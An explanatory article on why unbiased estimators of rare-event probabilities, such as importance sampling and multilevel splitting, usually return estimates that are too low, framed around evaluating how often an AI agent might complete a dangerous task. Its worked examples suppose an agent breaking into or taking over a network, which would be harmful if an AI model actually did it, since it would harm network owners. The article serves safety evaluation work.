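# Why unbiased estimates of rare-event probabilities usually come out too low

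## What do rare-event estimators do, and what does "unbiased" promise?

Rare-event estimation uses statistics and computer simulation to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary counting. Telecommunications engineers use it to check that a network loses no more than one data packet in a billion. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1996) cites that limit as the standard of its day. Chemists use it to compute how often a molecule finds its binding site. In 2026 several groups applied the same methods to harmful outputs of language models.

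An estimator is a procedure that uses random runs of a system to approximate an unknown quantity, here the probability p of the event. Each use produces one number, called an estimate. Many estimators in this field are unbiased, which means that the average of their estimates over infinitely many repetitions is exactly p. A single estimate can still be far from p, and with rare events it is usually too low. A few estimates far above p bring the average up to p.

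Suppose an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) completes a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected network, once in a million attempts. The evaluator does not know this rate and can run at most 3,000 attempts.

The evaluator would like to support an inability claim. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", which distinguishes it from arguments that rely on safeguards or on the system's good conduct. In the standard argument, as *Safety Cases* (2024) describes it, a red team designs proxy tasks, and the developer shows that the model fails them even after training aimed at passing them. If a system behaves randomly, no finite number of failures proves that it can't succeed, so the claim must instead be that its chance of completing the task is below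 a stated limit. Goemans and colleagues kept their risk threshold qualitative because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate numerical ones reliably. How low the limit must be depends on how many attempts there will be. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts yield one success on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

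### Direct sampling

The obvious estimator is direct sampling, which runs the unmodified system n times and divides the number of times the event occurs by n. In the evaluator's case, the chance that all 3,000 attempts fail is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%, and the estimate is then zero. In the other 0.3% of cases, the agent almost always succeeds exactly once, which gives an estimate of 1/3,000, 333 times too high. The estimate is always a multiple of 1/3,000, so it can never fall between zero and 1/3,000, where the true probability lies.

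Statisticians describe the scatter by the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimator divided by the true value. For direct sampling, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, give it as

√((1 − p) / (np)),

which for small p is very nearly 1/√(np). The evaluator's relative error is about 18, or 1,800% of the quantity of interest. Dividing by p matters here. A standard deviation of 0.00002 looks excellent until one sets it beside a probability of 0.000001.

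The expected number of successes is np, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number rather than on the number of runs itself. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 successes, and therefore about 100/p runs, which is 100 million for this agent. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, applies the same rule to p = 10⁻⁹ and gets 100 billion. No evaluator can do that many runs with an agent when a single run may last hours, so the methods below are designed to need fewer.

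### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered system, the proposal, in which the event is more common, and then corrects each run for the alteration. Write P(x) for the probability of a run x under the original system and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. The importance weight of the run is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimate is the average over n runs

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ),

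where h is 1 if the event occurred in that run and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the agent's task consists of six choices in a row, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so p = 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluator alters the agent so that it gets each choice right half the time. The altered agent succeeds in one run out of 64, so 3,000 runs produce about 47 successes. Each success has weight (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064, so the estimate is 47 × 0.000064 / 3,000, or 1.003 × 10⁻⁶. With the same number of runs, the relative error has dropped from 18 to about 0.14.

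Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a language model directly by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so both P and Q can be computed for any answer.

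The estimator is unbiased because a successful run x occurs with probability Q(x) and then contributes P(x)/Q(x). Its expected contribution is therefore P(x), and the sum of P(x) over all successful runs is p. This requires Q(x) to be above zero for every successful run that the original system could produce. If the proposal can never produce some of them, the average falls short of p by their total probability under P, however long the simulation lasts. Angell and colleagues guard against this partly by blending some of the original model into the proposal. The weights must also be exact. An evaluator who knows them only up to a constant usually divides by the sum of the weights. Owen shows that the resulting estimate approaches the true value as n grows, which is a weaker guarantee than being right on average at every n.

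The six-choice example makes the method look better than it often is, because every success had the same weight. Owen's own example is harder. He estimates the chance that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. Direct sampling produced the event twice in 10,000 runs, which suggests a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Owen then tried a proposal that made all ten tasks four times as long on average, and a single run out of 10,000 ended up with 43% of the total weight. The weights were more even when he lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1%. The direct estimate had been about six times too high. A count that high occurs in about 4% of such experiments, while 73% of them produce a count of zero. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*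 (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) warns that a poor proposal can even do worse than direct sampling.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the system alone and changes where the effort goes. The idea dates from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through nuclear shielding, and they credited it to John von Neumann. One chooses a series of levels of progress towards the event, each harder to reach than the last, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

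p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where p₁ is the chance of reaching the first level and each later factor is the chance of reaching a level for a run that has already reached the one before. Six levels at 0.1 each give one in a million. A factor of 0.1 is easy to measure with a few hundred runs.

In the agent's case, the evaluator starts 500 runs, and about 50 make the first right choice. The evaluator stops the rest, copies the state of each survivor until there are ten of each, and lets the 500 copies continue independently. About 50 of these make the second choice, and the evaluator copies them in the same way. After the sixth level, about 50 runs have completed the task. If every run had survived every level, there would have been 500 × 10⁵, or 50 million, finishers, so the estimate is 50 divided by 50 million, or one in a million. The whole procedure takes about 3,000 partial runs. If every run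 at a given level has the same 0.1 chance of reaching the next, the variance formula of Glasserman and colleagues gives a relative error of about 0.33.

The advantage over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. Bréhier and colleagues show that, in an idealized version of the method that places its levels as it goes, the work needed for a fixed relative error grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of p. Going from one in a million to one in a billion a little more than doubles that work, not counting the work of sorting the runs, while direct sampling needs a thousand times more.

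Copying a run multiplies the expected number of later successes by ten, and the final division by ten cancels this. The same argument applies at each level back to the start, so the estimator is unbiased even when some survivors are much more likely to succeed than others. The choice of score function, the measure of progress used to select which runs to copy, therefore affects the scatter of the estimates but not their average. If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero.

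Taking shortcuts, such as abandoning runs that have slipped far back and will probably fail, makes the estimator biased. Glasserman and colleagues calculated that, in a simple queue with 20 levels, abandoning every run that dropped five levels lowered the average estimate to 0.81 of the true value. Abandoning runs only after they dropped ten levels gave 0.996. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, identify another source of bias, the discrete time steps with which computers approximate continuous motion. Text does not have that problem because a model generates it token by token.

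Some problems have no partial runs to copy. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a randomly drawn prompt makes a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. They raised the severity threshold step by step and multiplied the conditional probabilities, as in splitting, but they had to find new prompts above each threshold by making small random changes to existing ones. Bréhier and colleagues note that random-walk procedures of this kind introduce a bias that vanishes only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

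### Weighted ensemble

Weighted ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating molecules, is related to splitting and both copies and merges samples. Liu and colleagues use it on text. They begin with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N, and let the model extend all of them by some tokens. They then sort the partial answers into bins by how likely each seems to end in the rare event, and give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Say a bin has four places and holds two partial answers, with weights 0.003 and 0.001. Each place goes to the first answer with probability 3/4 and to the second with probability 1/4, and each copy receives weight 0.001, a quarter of the bin's total. On average the first answer gets three copies, with a total weight of 0.003, the same as before. The same rule removes answers from crowded bins. The cycle repeats until the answers are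 complete, and the estimate is the total weight of those in which the event occurred. Since each answer keeps its weight on average, the estimator is unbiased however the bins are chosen. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008), in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, checked this with bins whose number changed at random during the simulation, and Aristoff (2016), in *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling*, proved it for bins that adapt to the results so far. For the estimator to be unbiased, each run must still follow the original system's probabilities between sortings.

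### Mean, median and skew

All of these proofs concern the average estimate, which can differ greatly from a typical one. For example, an artificial estimator that returns 0 in 99 uses out of 100 and 100p in the remaining one has mean 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100p = p, so it is unbiased. Its median, the middle value when the estimates are sorted by size, is 0. Such an estimator is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of large values, which pulls the mean above the median. It undershoots (gives an estimate below the true probability) in 99 uses out of 100 and overshoots by a factor of 100 in the other, so it never gives an estimate near p.

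The standard deviation of this lottery is p√99, so its relative error is just under 10. Relative error alone does not show whether estimates miss high or low. But an estimate of a probability cannot be negative, so it can fall at most p below the true value, and a relative error well above 1 has to come from large overshoots.

An estimator that always returned 0.9p would be biased, but anyone who wanted to know p would prefer it to direct sampling with 3,000 attempts. Unbiasedness guarantees that the average of enough independent estimates will approach p, however badly the bins or levels were chosen. But the evaluator with 3,000 attempts has only one estimate, which has a 0.3% chance of being 333p or more and is otherwise 0.

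## Why does an unbiased estimator usually come out too low?

An estimate can be many times larger than p but can fall below it by at most p, so it takes many low estimates to offset a very high one and average to p.

Suppose the estimates above p exceed it by 9p on average. An estimate below p can fall short by at most p, so undershoots must be at least nine times as common as overshoots for the errors to cancel. An unbiased estimator can overshoot most of the time only if the overshoots are small on average. For example, an estimator that returns 0 in one use out of 100 and about 1.01p in the others overshoots 99% of the time, but only by about 1%.

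Markov's inequality limits how often large overshoots can happen. For any estimator that is never negative and has mean p, and for any a above 1,

P(estimate ≥ a × p) ≤ 1/a.

If estimates of at least ap occur with probability q, they contribute at least q × ap to the mean. The other estimates are never negative and the mean is p, so qap is at most p, and q is at most 1/a. An estimate at least ten times too high can therefore occur in at most 10% of uses, and one at least 100 times too high in at most 1%. The artificial lottery that returns 100p once in 100 uses reaches this limit. The inequality also provides lower bounds on p. It puts no limit on undershoots, so an unbiased estimator could return 0 in 999,999 uses out of a million.

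People usually compare very small probabilities by orders of magnitude, and on that scale even the average estimate is too low because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For example, if the true probability is p, an estimator that returns 0.5p and 1.5p equally often has the correct mean, but the low estimate is off by a factor of 2 and the high one by only a factor of 1.5. The average of their logarithms is the logarithm of about 0.87p.

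*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) applies both inequalities to a different small number, the probability that a statistical model assigns to observed data. It calls the logarithm of an unbiased estimate a stochastic lower bound. As *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) defines the term, the bound's average does not exceed the true logarithm, and its chance of exceeding the true logarithm by more than b is below e⁻ᵇ. With b = 5, the chance that the estimate is more than 148 times the true probability is below 0.7%.

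The direction of the error depends on which quantity the estimator is unbiased for. Grosse and colleagues describe an older method, the harmonic mean estimator, whose weights are unbiased estimates of the reciprocal of the probability. By the same argument, its estimates of the reciprocal tend to be too low, so its estimates of the probability tend to be too high.

### Products of noisy factors

The two inequalities hold for every unbiased estimator of a probability, but they do not give the size of the typical error. For that one needs the distribution of the estimates, and many rare-event methods lead to roughly the same one because they multiply many uncertain factors. Multilevel splitting, for example, multiplies the estimated chances of passing each level. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

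ln(estimate/p) = ln(estimate₁/p₁) + … + ln(estimateₘ/pₘ).

A sum of many small errors that depend only weakly on each other is approximately normal. Call its mean μ and its variance s². The ratio estimate/p is then log-normal (its logarithm is normal), with an average of exp(μ + s²/2). For an unbiased estimator this average is 1, so μ = −s²/2.

The typical logarithm is therefore below zero, and it is further below zero when the estimates vary more. The median estimate is exp(−s²/2) × p. An estimate is too low with probability Φ(s/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

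| s | Relative error | Median estimate | Undershoots | At least 10 times too low | At least 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.61p | 69% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.14p | 84% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 90 | 0.011p | 93% | 77% | 1.2% |

When s rises from 2 to 3, large underestimates become much more common, while estimates at least ten times too high become slightly rarer but larger. At s = 3, half of the mean comes from estimates above 90p, which occur about once in 740 runs, so someone who runs the procedure 50 times will probably never see one.

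Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved that this distribution arises in particle methods, which are closely related to splitting. In these methods, a population of N copies moves through n steps, and each step contributes one factor to the estimate. In one of their examples, a medium may absorb a particle at any step, and the method estimates the particle's chance of surviving all n steps. If N and n grow in proportion, the estimate divided by the true value becomes log-normal, with s² proportional to n/N. Keeping the skew constant over twice as many steps therefore takes twice as many copies. If n stays fixed and only N grows, the estimates gather symmetrically around the true value. The proof assumes that there is a limit to how strongly any single step can favour some states over others, and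 that the effect of the starting state soon fades.

### Splitting under ideal conditions

Bréhier (2015) calculated s exactly for an idealized case of splitting in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. The algorithm keeps N copies of the system. In each iteration it discards the copy that has made the least progress and replaces it with a new one that gets further. Each iteration multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so after J iterations the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. J follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, with mean −N ln(p).

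For p = 10⁻¹⁰ and N = 100, the average number of iterations is 2,303 and the standard deviation is 48. The iteration counts are spread almost evenly around their mean, but the estimates are skewed. A run with 48 more iterations than the mean gives an estimate 38% lower than a run at the mean count, and a run with 48 fewer gives an estimate 62% higher.

Bréhier showed that if N and −ln(p) grow in proportion, the ratio of estimate to p becomes log-normal with

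s² = −ln(p)/N.

For p = 10⁻¹⁰, −ln(p) is 23. With 100 copies, s is 0.48, the median estimate is about 0.89p, and 59% of runs undershoot. With 10 copies, s is 1.52, the median falls to 0.32p, and 78% of runs undershoot. The exact Poisson distribution gives medians of 0.90p and 0.30p, so the limit is quite accurate even for such small populations. With 1,000 copies, the median is 0.99p. The skew is mild whenever the number of copies is many times −ln(p), which is easy to arrange because −ln(p) grows slowly as p shrinks.

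Practical problems rarely match the ideal case, which requires a score function that ranks every state by its true chance of ending in the event, and new copies drawn from exactly the right conditional distribution. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, point out that many applications meet neither condition. In their experiments, the choice of score function strongly affected the scatter of the estimates.

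Suppose that 50 copies survive a level and the score function gives them all the same score, although on average only one survivor in 100 has a real chance of success. The probability that none of the 50 is such a survivor is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, in which case the estimate is near zero. If the group contains one, it makes up 2% of the survivors instead of 1%, and the estimate is about twice too high. The formula for s² does not include this variation, so a large N alone does not show that the skew is mild.

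### Importance weights over long sequences

Importance sampling also multiplies factors. The importance weight of a language model's T-token answer is a product of T ratios, one per token. Each ratio averages 1 under the proposal.

Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically disagree by about 10% on a token's probability, and that these disagreements are independent. The logarithm of the weight then has variance 0.01T, so s is 1 for an answer of 100 tokens, 2 for 400 and 3 for 900. The table above therefore also describes the weights of single answers, with 1 in place of p. At 900 tokens the median weight is 0.011, although the average is still 1.

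*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, gives the general rule that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with T. In rare-event estimation, only the weights of answers in which the event occurs matter. Unlike the successes in the six-choice example, harmful answers can take very many forms, and their weights differ.

### How many samples does importance sampling need?

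Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found how large a sample must be before the estimate is likely to be close to p. The answer depends on how different the proposal is from the distribution of successful runs under the original system. Call that distribution P_A. It assigns P(x)/p to every successful run x and 0 to every other run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is here

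D = Σ P_A(x) × ln(P_A(x)/Q(x)).

D is the average of ln(P_A/Q) over successful runs of the original system. If the values of ln(P_A/Q) lie close to this average, importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples. In direct sampling, Q equals P, so P_A/Q is 1/p for every successful run and exp(D) is also 1/p. This agrees with the earlier rule that precision depends on np. A perfect proposal equals P_A, so D is 0 and one sample is enough. In the six-choice example, the proposal produces the one successful sequence with probability 1/64, so exp(D) is 64.

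The runs that make up most of p are typically exp(D) times rarer under the proposal than among successful runs of the original system. With far fewer than exp(D) samples, the evaluator will probably draw none of them and will miss their contribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis give this a precise form. With n = exp(D − t) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches even (1 − δ)p is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(P_A/Q) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ),

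where the second probability refers to successful runs of the original system. Both terms are small if t is large compared with the scatter of ln(P_A/Q). Too small a sample therefore almost always gives an estimate that is too low.

An estimate can come out too low even when the proposal makes the event almost certain. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the evaluator samples from a normal distribution centred at 10 instead of 0. Almost every sample then exceeds 5, but most of the true probability comes from values just above 5, where few samples land. With 1,000 samples, the smallest value is typically about 6.8, and the estimate is typically more than 10,000 times too low. With 100,000 samples, it is still more than ten times too low. The required sample size, exp(D), is about 540,000. If the evaluator centres the proposal at 5, half of the samples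 miss the event, but exp(D) falls to about 5. Guyader and Touchette (2020) stress in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* that a good proposal must make the event typical, but that this is not enough.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, worked out what the estimator returns when the sample is too small. They studied events that depend on the sum of many random steps, with sample sizes that grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the proposal does not go far enough towards the event, the estimate is zero until the sample is large enough to contain a success. If it goes too far, as in the example centred at 10, the estimator approximates the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one. As the sample grows, the smaller event expands until it includes the region that accounts for most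 of p, so the estimate starts too low and climbs towards p.

The required sample size can rise very quickly with the length of a sequence. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for coin tosses, D is proportional to the number of tosses. If the original coin lands heads 60% of the time and the proposal uses a fair coin, about 7 samples are enough for sequences of 100 tosses, and about 560 million for sequences of 1,000. A calculation based on the variance would give 10¹⁷ in the second case. Extremely rare, extremely large weights strongly affect the variance, but they affect D less because it averages logarithms, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains. The sample size calculated from the variance can even be infinite when D is small.

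Chatterjee and Diaconis leave some uncertainty about sample sizes near exp(D), which Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) remove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Their condition concerns a random successful run x of the original system. If the proposal had produced x, that run would have added P_A(x)/(nQ(x)) to the ratio of the estimate to p. The ratio converges to 1 if and only if this amount tends to zero in probability, which means that a typical successful run would contribute only a negligible part of the estimate. Counting successes can't replace this condition, because Beh and colleagues prove that for some proposals the expected number of successes grows without limit while the estimate fails to converge.

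Beh and colleagues also give a case in which importance sampling works extremely well. The original variable is normal, the event is that it exceeds a very high threshold, and the proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the values above the threshold. As the event gets rarer, D approaches 0.42, so the required sample size stops growing, whereas direct sampling needs many times 1/p samples. The importance sampling estimator has infinite variance once the threshold is high, so an estimator can have infinite relative error and still usually give estimates close to p. Beh and colleagues do not know whether the result extends to events of other shapes, and in practice the evaluator has to estimate the right mean and variance first.

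### Why averaging helps slowly

Repeating the procedure and averaging the estimates gives p in the long run, but the mean stays low until the repetitions include some of the rare large estimates. Each repetition takes as much work as the first.

Suppose an evaluator averages 100 independent estimates at s = 3. There is a 37% chance that none of them falls in the highest 1% of possible estimates, and in that case the expected average is 0.25p. With 1,000 estimates, there is also a 37% chance that none falls in the highest 0.1%, and the expected average is then still only 0.54p. The relative error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of estimates, so reducing it from 90 to 1 takes about 8,100 estimates, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 810,000.

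For the same effort, splitting is more accurate with one large population than with several small runs averaged together. In Bréhier's ideal case, the relative error of one run with N copies is √(p^(−1/N) − 1). For p = 10⁻¹⁰, ten runs with 10 copies each require about as many iterations as one run with 100 copies, but the average of the ten runs has a relative error of 0.95, while the single large run has one of 0.51. The large population averages out the errors at each level before they multiply, whereas the small runs are averaged only after their errors have multiplied and produced the long tail.

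### Skew and true bias

Running more repetitions does not correct a biased estimator. In a small set of results, though, bias and skew can look alike, because both may give mostly low numbers. Researchers who study splitting use the term "apparent bias" for the false impression of bias that an unbiased estimator gives before the rare large estimates have appeared. Bréhier, Gazeau and their co-authors saw this when they estimated the same probability with different score functions. With too few runs, the confidence intervals did not overlap.

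Capping the importance weights actually biases the estimator. *PipelineRL* (2025), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, notes that practitioners truncate the weights to reduce variance. If the weights are log-normal with s = 2 and the evaluator caps them at ten times their average, the cap affects only 1.6% of the weights but lowers the mean to 0.72 of its true value. A steadier signal may justify this bias in training, but in rare-event estimation the cap reduces the overestimates that would have balanced the low estimates.

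Training methods also replace the weight of the whole answer with something more stable. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the common practice of weighting each token separately, an approximation. Another method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, and *VESPO* points out that this makes the bias depend on length. If every ratio is 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 at any length, but the correct weight is about 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

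Self-normalized estimates, which divide by the sum of the weights, are biased, and their error can go in either direction, so the rule that estimates usually come out too low does not apply to them. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an event for which, when the sample is too small, the self-normalized estimate is almost always exactly 1, whatever the true probability, because all the samples come from the region where the event occurs and the numerator equals the denominator.

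Coding errors can bias a splitting estimator that is unbiased in theory. Bréhier, Gazeau and their co-authors point out that in systems that move in discrete steps, several copies can reach exactly the same highest score. The program has to handle these ties correctly when it discards copies, and restart each new copy from the right point on the path it duplicates. In their experiments, both were important for getting the right average.

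### When the skew is negligible

When an unbiased estimator has a small relative error, its median is close to the true probability p, because the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. If the relative error is 0.1, the median estimate is between 0.9p and 1.1p. The splitting estimate in the six-choice example had a relative error of 0.33. For that error, the log-normal model gives a median of 0.95p and puts 56% of runs below p. This shortfall hardly matters in practice. These figures require the true relative error, and the value an evaluator calculates from the same runs may be much too small, especially if *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) is right that a proposal can miss an entire region of the event without any sign that it has done so.

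With direct sampling, the skew depends on the expected number of successes. If that number is below about 0.69, more than half of all experiments record no success, so the median estimate is zero. For an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts, this holds up to about 693,000 attempts. With 100 expected successes, 49% of experiments give an estimate below the true probability, and the skew is almost gone.

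## How can a result look settled when a route to the event has been missed?

Evaluators usually use the scatter among repeated estimates to judge how far off an estimate may be. But when an event can happen in several ways and nearly every run finds only one of them, the estimates can agree closely and still be far too low. A single missed route is enough to cause this, unlike the log-normal skew, which comes from many small errors that multiply.

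### A two-route example

Suppose an agent can take over a network in two ways. On route A, it guesses a password and gets a foothold in 1 in 10 attempts, but from there it gains full control only 1 time in 100,000. On route B, it finds a flaw in the server software in only 1 in 10,000 attempts, but from there it gains full control 1 time in 10. Route A contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ to the probability of success, and route B contributes 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The true probability p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and 91% of it comes from route B.

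The evaluator uses multilevel splitting with 100 starting runs and treats a foothold of either kind as the first level. Assume the later stages use enough copies for the evaluator to measure each survivor's chance of success exactly. The estimate is then the sum of these chances divided by 100.

About ten runs reach the first level by route A. The chance that none reaches it by route B is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%, and the estimate is then about 10 × 10⁻⁵ / 100 = 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times too low. In the other 1% of cases there is almost always exactly one run on route B. It adds 0.1/100 = 10⁻³ to the estimate, which ends up 91 times too high. The average over both cases is

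0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1.001 × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

so the estimator is unbiased.

The low estimates differ only because the number of survivors on route A varies, and 97% of these estimates lie between 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. An evaluator who repeats the procedure 20 times has an 82% chance of never encountering route B. If that happens, the mean of the 20 estimates is about 10⁻⁶, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.87 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.13 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is almost ten times the upper end of that interval, and more repetitions that miss route B would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

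If route B first appears in the tenth repetition, the running mean jumps from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴, and the upper end of the interval rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The mean is now nine times too high, and it falls slowly as more low estimates are added. An evaluator might mistake the large estimate for a programming error and discard it, although it is the only one of the ten that includes the main route.

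Route B gets missed because runs on route A outnumber those on route B by 1,000 to 1 at the first level, even though route B accounts for ten times as many successful runs. Splitting can copy a run on route B only after one has reached the first level, and the chance of that happening depends on the total number of starting runs. With 10,000 starting runs, whether in one large experiment or 100 small ones, the chance of missing route B is still 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000.

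A better score function needs far fewer runs. Suppose an agent on route B identifies the software version in one attempt out of 100, and then finds the flaw one time in 100. The evaluator counts the identification as progress and copies the runs that achieve it. With 100 starting runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one identifies the version, and if exactly one does, the estimate is about right. But the evaluator has to know about route B already to design this score function.

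### The two-channel experiment

Bréhier and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation small enough to repeat millions of times. A particle moves at random across a two-dimensional energy landscape with two deep wells, centred near (−1, 0) and (1, 0). It starts at (−0.9, 0), near the left-hand centre. The event occurs if the particle reaches a small disc around the right-hand centre before it enters a similar disc around the left-hand one. It can cross by an upper channel, through a shallow third well near (0, 1.5), or by a lower channel, over a pass near (0, −0.5). At lower temperatures the random motion is weaker and crossings are rarer. The main experiments used three temperatures, at which the probability of crossing ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

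Bréhier and colleagues used adaptive splitting with 100 copies of the particle's path, replacing each discarded copy with a branch from another. They repeated the procedure up to six million times with each of three score functions: the distance from the left-hand centre, the closeness to the right-hand centre, and the horizontal coordinate. They recorded which channel the successful copies took. The table gives their results for two of the score functions at the lowest of the three temperatures.

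| | Distance from the left-hand centre | Horizontal coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, lower channel only | 48% | 99% |
| Of these, upper channel only | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate, lower channel only | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average estimate, upper channel only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Overall mean | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
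| Probability of crossing by the upper channel, with 95% interval | (4.6 ± 0.1) × 10⁻¹¹ | (5.0 ± 3.5) × 10⁻¹¹ |

With the horizontal coordinate, almost every repetition missed the upper channel, although about three quarters of all crossings use it. The typical estimate was therefore less than a third of the true probability. Roughly 2,200 of the six million repetitions used only the upper channel, but they accounted for about three quarters of the overall mean because their average estimate was almost 8,000 times that of the lower-channel repetitions.

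The two score functions rate the shallow well on the upper channel very differently. Its distance from the left-hand centre is 1.83, close to the stopping level of 1.9, so a particle there counts as nearly finished. But its horizontal coordinate is 0, only halfway between the start at −0.9 and the stopping level of 0.9. The horizontal coordinate also does not depend on height, so climbing towards the upper channel does not itself raise a copy's score, and the copy can be discarded in favour of others on the lower channel.

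When the distance was the score function, most repetitions also used only one channel. But each channel came up about half the time, and the average estimates for the two differed by only a factor of three. Missing a channel in one repetition did little harm, because other repetitions soon made up for it. With the horizontal coordinate, repetitions nearly always missed the same channel, so very rare and very large estimates had to compensate.

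The distance gave a more accurate mean than the horizontal coordinate, but counting failed repetitions would have ranked it as the worse score function. With the distance, 38% of repetitions returned zero, compared with 8% for the horizontal coordinate. Copies in the shallow well often fell back to the start without getting any further than the path they had branched from, and the whole population could then die out.

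### Jumps and conflicting intervals

The rare large estimates appeared as sudden jumps in the running mean. Bréhier and colleagues plotted the upper channel's contribution separately, and it jumped at the same repetitions as the total.

In a separate tally of six million repetitions with the horizontal coordinate as the score function, the mean estimate was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but without the 100 largest estimates it would have been 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Estimates that large occurred about once in 60,000 repetitions, so a researcher who stopped after 10,000 would have had an 85% chance of seeing none. With the distance as the score function, leaving out the 100 largest estimates lowered the mean only from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

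Before a jump, the variance among the estimates is far too small, so the confidence interval calculated from it is far too narrow. This caused the apparent bias, in which the intervals for different score functions did not overlap. With enough repetitions, the intervals did overlap at all three temperatures, but lower temperatures required more repetitions. At a still lower temperature, six million were not enough.

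A large estimate can also make the running mean too high. When the score function was the closeness to the right-hand centre, six million repetitions at the lowest of the three main temperatures gave a mean of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about twice the figure obtained with the distance. A low running mean is typical of an experiment that has not yet found the main route, but after a few large estimates the mean may stay too high for a long time.

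### Why 100 copies are not 100 independent attempts

In the experiment, only 1% of the non-zero repetitions at the lowest temperature used both channels, with either score function, even though each repetition had 100 copies. This happens because the copies at the end share most of their history. In one example with 20 copies, Bréhier and colleagues traced all 20 final paths back to two ancestors.

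In the idealized version of the algorithm, each copy is equally likely to be the next one discarded, and its replacement branches from another copy chosen at random. With 100 copies, estimating a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ takes about 2,350 replacements. By then, on average, only about four of the 100 original paths still have descendants.

If those few paths all took the lower channel early on, the 100 successful crossings in the final population give no information about the upper channel. The large number of successes measures only how well the algorithm explored the route it happened to keep. Bréhier and colleagues note that larger populations retain more ancestors and can find both channels in a single repetition.

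### A comparison with a single path

The crossings in this experiment were very rare and could happen through either of two channels. To find out whether the rarity or the existence of two channels caused the instability, Bréhier and colleagues used a second landscape, whose shape depends on one parameter. It describes two coupled quantities, x and y, which both have to change from −1 to 1.

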